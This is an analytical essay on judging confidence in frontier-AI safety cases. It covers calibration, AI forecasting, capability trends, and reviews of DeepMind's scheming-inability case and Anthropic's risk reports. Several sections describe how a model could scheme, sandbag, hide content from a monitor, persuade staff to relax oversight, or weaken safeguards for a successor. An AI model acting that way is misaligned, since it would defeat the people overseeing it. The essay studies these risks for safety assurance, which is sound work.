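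A team can look for such gaps with a pre-mortem, in which it imagines that the safety case has failed and asks for the most likely reason. Barrett and colleagues recommend it for the developer's own meetings. For the cyber example, the team might imagine that a novel attack has caused $5 billion of damage a year after release. One person might suggest that monitoring detected the attack but nobody realized AI was involved, and another that most of the damage happened on the first day. The first answer reveals a missing premise about recognizing AI-enabled attacks, and the second challenges the neighboring claim that seven days is soon enough. Because everyone has agreed to assume failure, people can answer without accusing a colleague of bad work.

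Checklists prompt people to look in places they might otherwise skip. The one by Barrett and colleagues covers insiders, interactions with other systems, and whether separate safety cases make compatible assumptions. It also gives the example of a team including at least one threat that is absent from the literature. But a checklist can only remind people of the kinds of problem its writers thought of. Language models can suggest further defeaters, but according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), existing approaches have limited coverage and still rely on human judgement.

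*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends looking for simplifications in the argument and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. For example, calling the system "offline" treats it as if it existed in only one place. The paper also recommends comparing the case with outside sources, explaining any surprises, and treating a decision-maker's unease as a reason to look for a doubt that nobody has written down. The researchers found that looking for simplifications and comparing the case with outside sources were the most valuable additions to current practice, but they were testing their own method, on only two scenarios.

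Reviewers can find a missing hazard more easily if they start from the harm instead of the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, outside reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm and compared them with Google DeepMind's. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. They also described how one model might weaken a company's safety systems and leave an opening for its successor, a hazard that an argument about what a single model can do doesn't cover.

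A reviewer could add an eighth part to the cyber example, stating that nothing important is missing. If that part had a probability of 0.8, confidence would fall from 17% to 14%. Nothing in the argument could justify the 0.8, but the overlap between separate searches might give some idea of how much is missing, as it did for undetected attacks. Suppose two teams look for defeaters independently, one finds 12 and the other 10, and four appear on both lists. That suggests about 30 defeaters in all, of which the teams have found 18. The true number is probably higher, because a defeater that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other. The estimate also can't be used to identify the missing defeaters.

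## Why confidence about advanced AI is hard to calibrate

Barrett and colleagues invented the seven numbers in the cyber example. A company that replaced them with its own reviewers' estimates would still need to know whether those reviewers are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the claims they rate at 90% turn out to be true.

Suppose three reviewers rate the same 20 claims, and 12 of the claims later prove true:

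| Reviewer | Estimates | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% for every claim | No, only 60% were true | 0.33 |
| Ben | 60% for every claim | Yes | 0.24 |
| Chloe | 90% for ten claims, nine of them true, and 30% for the other ten, three of them true | Yes | 0.15 |

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between each estimate and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing about the claims can score 0.25 by always answering 50%, and Ana did worse than that. Chloe's estimates can help the company choose which claims to work on, but Ben's can't, even though he is perfectly calibrated.

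Ana might give the same answers a month later, and five colleagues she had trained might give them too. The answers would then be repeatable and the experts would agree, but her 90% estimate would still be wrong. A company can measure repeatability and agreement quickly, but it can measure calibration only after learning which claims were true.

### Few outcomes to learn from

A weather forecaster learns every day whether a forecast was right, but an AI developer might write only a few safety cases a year, and severe harm should be rare even if some of those cases are poor.

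Suppose a company has 99% confidence in each of 20 safety cases, when 95% would have been right. If the cases are independent, the company has a 36% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 82% if 99% were right. A perfect record would therefore favor 99% over 95% by only 2.3 to 1. The same record would favor 99.9% over 99% by only 1.2 to 1, and the most serious risks require confidence at least that high.

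Even this calculation treats the 20 cases as alike, but the company would probably have changed the model, its tools and its safeguards between the first case and the last. Reviewers who correctly judged that weak models could do little harm may be bad at judging whether monitoring will contain a strong one.

A year without a disaster also doesn't show that the argument in the safety case was right. In the cyber example, the seven-day claim may have gone untested because nobody attempted a novel attack, attackers preferred another company's model, or the victims' own defenses held. And if the company cancels a release because reviewers have 40% confidence in the safety case, nobody finds out whether the system would have been safe.

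Reviewers can get some practice on narrower predictions, such as how long the next unannounced shutdown drill will take, whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within 100 hours, or how the next model will score on a hacking test. A few dozen such predictions would be enough to show that a reviewer was as overconfident as Ana. But drills happen often and follow a known script, so a good record of predicting them is only weak evidence that someone can predict what an unfamiliar attacker will do.

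### A panel of fifty simulated experts

Barrett and colleagues wanted a way to estimate probabilities that they could test on questions with known answers. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the panel's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date, playing 40 roles such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed least between rounds.

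The test consisted of 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Users had posted all of them after 1 December 2023, and the model's knowledge ended in October 2023. The panel got a better calibration score than the Metaculus forecasters. Barrett and colleagues took this as preliminary support for using it on safety cases, and asked it how likely investigators were to confirm each of eight defeaters from the cyber template:

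| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut systems down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see all the ways others enhance the model | 62% |
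| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% |

The comparison with Metaculus is weaker evidence than it sounds. Barrett and colleagues attribute the panel's better score to its less extreme probabilities, but Ben's estimates show that someone can be well calibrated just by staying near the average, while knowing little about any particular question. The human forecasts were also taken when each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's knowledge cutoff. Barrett and colleagues fairly point out that this put the panel at a disadvantage, but it also gave the humans good reason to give more extreme probabilities, because some of the answers were nearly certain by then.

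A hundred questions is also a small sample. If ten of them received estimates near 90%, the share that came true would typically miss 90% by nine or ten percentage points through luck, even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated. Barrett and colleagues limit their claim to the questions they selected. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, warns that tests on questions with known answers are error-prone because information about the answers often leaks in. The October cutoff guards against the most obvious leak, in which the model learned the outcome in training.

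The larger difficulty is that the defeaters can't be checked against outcomes. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" specifies no date or test, so nobody will ever be able to score the panel's 71% estimate. Read literally, the statement is almost certainly true, because it requires only that this be possible. The panel must have been estimating something else, and we can't tell what from the number alone.

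Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times and found that its estimates varied little, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points. They present this consistency as a benefit, and it does show that the method is repeatable. But copies of one model share training data and therefore many of their mistakes. Suppose all 50 simulated experts overestimate by 15 percentage points, and each also has its own random error of about 20 points. Averaging reduces the random error to about three points but does not reduce the shared overestimate, so reruns would differ by only about three points and all would be about 15 points too high.

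The design also encourages agreement, since the experts see each other's answers and stop once those answers are close. Disagreement may still be a useful warning of error. The panel tended to be wrong more often on questions where its answers varied more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

### Forecasting records since then

AI forecasters have improved greatly since that experiment. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. In October 2025, the best model in its sample had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better) and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that was statistically indistinguishable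 from superforecasters on the benchmark. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of these systems also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions are often about one-off events.

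Some forecasters dispute how much this means. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems which keep improving are being compared with human scores from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment for this grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters on the market questions receive the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark clearly beat that price, so a system could do very well by copying it.

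Metaculus avoids the first problem by running live contests between AI systems and professionals. The professionals won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin easily explained by chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so a larger team does not necessarily forecast better.

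These are mostly specialized systems that search for current information and combine several forecasts. A company that simply asks a chatbot for a probability may do much worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and mostly less accurate than the base rate alone.

A company repeating the panel experiment today could therefore use far better forecasters, but for a safety case they would have to answer a different kind of question. P(C|E) is a conditional probability, and a decision to deploy depends on what would happen *if* the company released the system with certain safeguards. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI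 Forecasting Agenda* that experts expect gradual improvement but still think the systems are worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the company wants to know about causes. Companies that run monthly shutdown drills may take systems offline faster than others, but perhaps only because careful companies do both. An accurate forecast of shutdown times among companies that drill would then overstate the effect of the drills. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game they can replay from the same saved position with one thing changed. A developer could run a similar test with simulated attacks on a test network, though it would still have to argue that the simulation resembled real attacks.

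### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with excellent general records have done badly on AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI has also solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. In summer 2026, top forecasters had given a 5% chance of this happening before the end of the year, as Alexander recounts.

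Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

This doesn't mean that a company should always ask experts instead of superforecasters. The 2022 tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Those questions were all near-term, so the results can't show which group is right about a catastrophe later in the century.

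Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. The evaluation organization METR measures time horizons as AISI does, but at a 50% success rate instead of 80%. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours.

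But the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to Cotra's original guess. Those figures came from new, harder tasks, so they don't settle whether the original forecast was too low.

An inability argument assumes that a model can't do something, and often that it will stay unable for as long as the safety case applies. Reviewers who underestimate progress will be overconfident in both assumptions. They could try to correct for past errors, for example by making every predicted date earlier, but they have less evidence for such a correction than the number of past errors suggests. Dozens of forecasts may have been wrong for the same reason, that general progress was faster than expected, in which case they amount to little more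 than one observation.

### Errors with a shared cause

The same problem can arise within a single safety case. Seven independent parts at 99.3% each give 95% confidence in the cyber example's seven-day claim. If the reviewers overlooked a possible problem that has a 5% chance of being real and would defeat the whole argument, confidence should be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

| Chance of the shared problem | Confidence with each part at 99.3% | Confidence if every part were otherwise certain |
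|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% |
| 1% | 94% | 99% |
| 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% | 90% |

More work on the separate parts can't raise overall confidence above the figure in the last column. With a 5% chance of a shared problem, the company would need 100% confidence in each part to reach its 95% target. With a 2% chance, it would need about 99.6% in each part.

The 99.3% figures here are all too high because they leave out the shared problem. Anyone who had allowed for a 5% chance of something that would make a part false could not have given that part 99.3%. This is consistent with the earlier point that 95% confidence in each part is enough if all seven always fail together. That point applies when the estimates already include the shared problem.

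Barrett and colleagues note that monitoring, revision and removal may share research insights as well as a budget and a team. The shared insights are easier to overlook. If the company's researchers misunderstand how AI would help attackers, the monitoring team may look for the wrong signs, and those revising the safety case may not realize it needs to change. Giving each team its own staff and money would not help, because they would all still rely on the same mistaken theory.

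AI can introduce another shared cause of error. Developers increasingly use it to produce safety documents, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that such documents may seem coherent even though nobody really understands the system. If one model drafts the argument, suggests the defeaters and estimates their probabilities, it may miss the same flaw each time. Using a different model would help only if it missed different flaws. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could likewise undermine every capability result at once.

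Shared causes can also make a record of past predictions look too good. Suppose a company checks its leaf claims every year, and each year there is a 5% chance of a problem that makes most of them false at once. The company has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it does, its reviewers will see that claims they had rated at 99.3% were true about 99.3% of the time, across perhaps hundreds of claims. They would have good evidence about ordinary errors, but only ten years of evidence about the shared problem, which didn't happen in any of them.

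### How long confidence lasts

A reviewer's correct conclusion about a system can become false within months if the system or its surroundings change. With a hypothetical 3% chance each month of a change that made a claim false, 95% confidence in that claim would fall to 79% after six months and 66% after a year. A developer that gives a single confidence figure with no date is in effect assuming that the chance of such a change is zero.

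AI capabilities are changing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold a year. METR's earlier estimate (2025, by authors including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan) was a doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than threefold a year.

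Suppose a safety case covers a company's newest model, which has a time horizon of ten hours, and the reviewers worry about an attack that would take an expert 40 hours. The horizon would reach 40 hours after two doublings, which take 14 months at the older rate and a little over seven at the newer one. The margin isn't entirely safe even now, because a model with a ten-hour horizon may already complete some tasks that take an expert 40 hours.

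Two reanalyses suggest that such dates are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the example, if the 40 hours is right, the margin lasts about three months if the model's real horizon is 2.3 times longer than measured, and more than 11 months if it is 2.3 times shorter.

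Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Advancing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost regularly with task length, which gives some support to using the trend for longer tasks. A developer still has to check that the trend holds for attacks, since most of METR's tasks are ordinary software work.

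The trend also describes successive new models, and a single model's abilities don't double within four months of its release. If the safety case covers only one model, confidence in it should fall more slowly, but it will still fall as users find better instructions and tools and can afford to run the model for longer. If the case covers a product whose underlying model the company keeps replacing, the full trend applies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists challenges to the claim that a company can take an AI agent down in time, including growth in capability during the period the claim covers.

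Arguments that rely on oversight can also become outdated. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

A developer can therefore set a date after which it will no longer rely on its confidence without a review, and list events that would bring the date forward, such as a new model, a sharp fall in running costs or a higher score on a hacking test. In the example above, it would be prudent to hold the review after three months, and waiting a year would be far too late.

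### Whether rough estimates are worth making

Some researchers conclude that developers won't be able to justify high confidence in time. Early in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if companies built AI within four years that surpassed top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, they would have less than a 20% chance of producing "high-assurance" safety cases for it. Such a case would have to show, in a form that others could audit, that the risk of an existential catastrophe was very low, perhaps 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

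Security is one obstacle. Greenblatt thinks a safety case for advanced AI would have to show that the most capable governments could not steal the model even if they made it a top priority, and doubts that any company could manage this within four years without crippling its own work.

The other is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Estimates of this risk depend heavily on prior beliefs, because current tests do little to change them. Greenblatt sees only a 15% chance that nearly all the evidence turns out favorably and lowers the probability of scheming to about 3%. To lower it further to 0.25%, the developer would need more evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1. That evidence might come from a control argument, which tries to show that the developer could contain the model even if it were scheming. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that the developer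 could not make a control argument strong enough to cut the risk tenfold without becoming uncompetitive.

Earlier AI systems might do much of the safety research. Greenblatt calculates that, on optimistic assumptions, they could add the equivalent of six years of work before the most capable systems arrive. Five of those years would come from systems powerful enough that they might sabotage the research, so those systems would need safety cases of their own.

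Greenblatt's strongest point is that a system can have a good chance of being safe without there being strong evidence that it is. Suppose ten companies each build such a system, eight of the systems are safe, and no available test can identify which ones. A perfectly calibrated reviewer would have 80% confidence in each. Only evidence that distinguished the safe systems from the other two, not better calibration, could raise that figure for the safe ones, and Greenblatt expects such evidence to be scarce.

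The forecast is a single conditional estimate, and nobody can score it unless such a system is built within the four years. The 0.25% threshold is Greenblatt's own guess at an acceptable risk. A 5% threshold would be easier to meet, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably still require very strong security.

Barrett and colleagues accept much of this. They call it an open question whether any practical method could achieve the confidence needed for catastrophic risks, but they still recommend assessing confidence because they expect doing so to produce better safety cases. The later trials in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* give some support to that expectation. In the two scenarios studied, having to justify that people understood the system well enough led the researchers to change the decision, the system and the safety argument.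 Neither scenario was a real deployment, and the researchers did not measure whether the changes improved safety.

The best argument for rough estimates is that many decisions need only a comparison. If reviewers put the doubt in one deployment plan at 10% and in another at 30%, the company can correctly choose the first even if both figures should be twice as high. Greenblatt doesn't dispute this, and thinks estimating risk is often more useful than trying to write a safety case when development would go ahead anyway.

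Comparing confidence in two safety arguments is reliable only if reviewers' errors affect both about equally. Suppose a company is choosing between an inability argument and a control argument. Reviewers who underestimate AI progress will be overconfident in the inability argument. They may be less overconfident in the control argument, which already assumes a capable model. If they have 90% confidence in the inability argument when 70% is justified, and 80% in the control argument when 75% is justified, they will choose the inability argument even though the control argument deserves more confidence.

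## How confidence assessments guide reviewers and decision-makers

A company choosing between two safety arguments has usually written both, and it may hope that the one allowing an earlier release is better. Outside reviewers have less reason to hope for a particular answer, but they can adopt the company's confidence without noticing. The order in which they work affects how easily this happens.

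### What to read last

The recommendations in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* imply an order for the review. Reviewers first establish what the top-level claim means and which decision depends on it, since a case that justifies letting 50 researchers test a model may not justify a public release. They then judge how much confidence the decision requires, based on how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems it could reach, and how easily someone could stop it. Next, they work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and which parts of the argument limit confidence most. They read the developer's own account of the argument's weakest points, the remaining risks and overall confidence only after this analysis.

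This order helps reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already seen. Suppose a reviewer of the cyber example would have given detection 50%, but reads that the company gave it 90% and settles on 75%. A director who sees both figures may think an independent expert roughly agrees with the company, when the company's figure raised the reviewer's estimate. If the reviewer writes down 50% before seeing the company's figure, the director sees a gap of 40 percentage points and can ask what explains it.

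Setting the required confidence early also makes people less likely to decide that 90% is enough just because they know the case has reached 90%.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is harder to avoid. Reviewers can reduce it by starting from the possible harms instead of the developer's argument. The DeepMind reviewers also followed the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was *not* safe, and they formed individual opinions before discussing them as a group.

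That attitude creates its own bias. Someone determined to find faults will find some in almost any safety case, so the number of objections matters much less than whether any of them would change the decision. The recommended order also comes from one team's experience, and no second team tried a different order for comparison.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The team reviewed a 2025 case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Stephen Barrett led both the team and the work on the cyber example. Robin Bloomfield, one of the two developers of Assurance 2.0, took part in the review.

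The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review reports no reply to the criticisms, so readers have only the reviewers' side.

DeepMind argues first that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the best humans, and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them, because it did badly on tests of both.

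An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on its first branch. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the awareness. If these judgements are independent, there is a 96% chance that it lacks at least one. But if the reviewer is only 70% confident in the first branch, that severe harm requires both abilities, the probability that the whole argument holds is 0.7 × 0.96, or 67%. Perfect test results would raise this only to 70%, while certainty about the first branch would raise it to 96%.

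The reviewers doubted the first branch. A stealthy model might not need to work out its situation if its instructions already describe the company's systems. A model that understood its situation but lacked stealth might openly persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended arguing that the model lacks *both* abilities, which is a much harder standard to meet. With the same invented figures, the chance that it lacks both is 64%.

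The reviewers also struggled to tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they listed 14 possible purposes. DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products such as Android and Chrome. The reviewers judged that the case needed a high level of rigor because the possible harm was severe, many systems might be exposed, and scheming would by its nature be hard to notice and stop.

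### How strongly the tests supported the claims

The reviewers rated how strongly the evidence supported each claim, on a verbal scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Evidence on stealth | Evidence on situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that would matter in real use | Weak | Weak |

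Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and then hide the traces. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. A third test required a long strategy, so a model might fail it through bad planning rather than lack of stealth. In a fourth, models tried to steer people toward bad decisions and succeeded without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers counted this as weak evidence against the claim, though they thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

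Nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness required the model to realize that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought the 11 tests amounted to about three distinct ones. If each distinct test had a likelihood ratio of 2, three of them would have a combined ratio of 8, while 11 would have a combined ratio of 2,048.

The tests also ran in single sessions, so they could not show what a model might learn about its surroundings over weeks of work. They could not distinguish a model that was unaware of its situation from one that was aware but chose not to act on that knowledge, either.

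The reviewers chose not to publish their own likelihood ratios because the estimates would have been highly subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two people who did this weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". This supports the view that the process of assessing confidence matters more than the resulting figures, but only modestly, because it comes from two people working on one case.

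### Two accidents as counterexamples

To justify the high standard for stealth, DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, an AI under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to cause such harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that made an intuitive comparison with human employees.

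They offered two counterexamples. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage may have cost more than $2 billion in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system made one bad change that ordinary checks failed to stop.

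Knight Capital is a weaker example than it first appears because its loss was less than half the reviewers' financial threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own thresholds: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The CrowdStrike outage does meet it, which is enough to refute DeepMind's premise as written. It is weaker evidence against the inference about AI, because both incidents were accidents and nobody had to hide a motive. A model deliberately causing such an outage would have to make its sabotage look like a mistake, which may take some stealth. But it probably wouldn't take as much stealth as the best humans have, so the reviewers' objection to the threshold still holds.

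### Three cases against the safety case

The team then developed its most serious objections into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that harm will occur.

The first is against the use of test results and combines six objections, any of which the reviewers consider enough if it is strong. One is that DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging. Another is that claims about severe harm typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish by testing a system from the outside. This second objection is too broad, because it would defeat every inability argument based on tests, however well designed the tests were. Regulators can also approve a system in stages without having the whole guarantee at the start, as the aviation example showed.

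The second doubt concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it, or how quickly. An AI can produce more output than people can realistically check, and the people checking may grow tired of alerts or trust the system too much. The model may also help write the software that monitors it and its successors. This doubt is the most damaging of the three because the first branch of the argument depends on oversight working. DeepMind had listed several of the same doubts itself but had not resolved them.

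The third is that DeepMind tested the product but offered no evidence about the organization behind it. A test of one version is weak evidence about the next unless the company controls changes carefully. Tests also can't show whether managers would keep up the oversight once it became expensive, or whether the people running the evaluations were competent. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all require evidence about the organization as well as product tests.

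The reviewers acknowledge that many of these problems reflect the state of the field, and they praise DeepMind for publishing a case that is more explicit than most about its structure and weaknesses. Some of their objections concern form, such as evidence attached to claims without a connecting argument. DeepMind had not agreed to follow Assurance 2.0, so those objections matter only where the missing argument hides a real gap.

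### Why the reviewers gave no figure

The reviewers declined to assess overall confidence in DeepMind's safety case. They thought such an assessment was normally most useful once an argument is logically sound and its defeaters have been dealt with, and the case met neither condition. They could not treat the doubts DeepMind left open as residual doubts, because DeepMind had not estimated the risk from them or explained why that risk was acceptable.

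If the reviewers give no confidence estimate, a manager should take that to mean the case is not ready. But a company whose staff are already using the model still has to decide whether to let them continue, and a rough estimate might help more than none. The reviewers therefore ask developers to at least identify what they consider the weakest parts of the case, which takes little work and does not require a sound argument.

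Much of the benefit seems to have come at the start, when each reviewer read the case alone and noted any doubts. Their combined notes included many of the problems that the team later developed in detail, and the more experienced reviewers found more of them. The team thinks that with closer contact it might have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information. A developer could therefore ask a few experienced people for a first reading, fix the obvious gaps, and save the longer review for a case that has a chance of passing. A single round of criticism took four person-months, and companies under commercial pressure will want faster answers.

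### Agreeing with Anthropic for different reasons

Reviewers with more access can go further. METR has examined a series of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. These reports are not formal safety cases, but they have a similar purpose, and the latest is organized around numbered claims.

In its first sabotage risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of the models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, which obtained further nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

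In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but had concerns about the strength of the reasoning. METR mainly disagreed about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning how likely it was to detect misalignment if the model had any.

The more sensitive an assessment is, the more a clean result should reduce a reviewer's concern. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% belief that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model would always pass. If the assessment detects 90% of misaligned models, a pass reduces that belief to 2.4%. If it detects only half of them, the belief falls only to 11%. Two people who estimate the sensitivity differently can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same clean result shows that the risk is very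 low.

METR judged another argument more harshly. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Someone can accept that judgement of the argument without believing that the risk was high.

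METR separated these two judgements most clearly in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

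An executive who hears only that METR agreed would miss what matters most for the next decision. Imagine two reviewers who are both 97% confident that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Each thinks that either limited ability or good safeguards would be enough, and that the two are independent:

| | Model lacks the ability | Safeguards would hold | Overall confidence | If the next model has the ability |
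|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 95% | 40% | 97% | 40% |
| Reviewer B | 40% | 95% | 97% | 95% |

Reviewers A and B agree completely about the current model. A more capable model would remove most of reviewer A's reasons for confidence but few of reviewer B's. METR's reasoning in October resembles reviewer A's, and capabilities are improving quickly, so METR's agreement with Anthropic may not last long.

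### Confidence expressed in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses much of its confidence in words. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that severe and pervasive undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". The report gives four supporting reasons. Evidence from earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behavior and an examination of how Anthropic trained the models in question each make it "somewhat unlikely".

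Whether these four reasons add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the reasons are independent, their doubts multiply, leaving 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.2, or about 0.5%. But if one kind of well-hidden misalignment would escape all four, the last three might add nothing to the first, and the doubt could still be 20%. These percentages are invented. An executive needs the real ones, or at least an explanation of why Anthropic thinks the four reasons would not all fail together.

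Anthropic's report also includes a review by its own AI model, Claude, of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is poor evidence about misalignment that could affect Claude itself.

### What reviewers can see and publish

Reviewers who depend on a company for access may have less freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October 2026 review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its feedback, none of which affected their conclusions. Their review was relatively light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

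METR had much more access the following month, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know what is missing but still have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of it.

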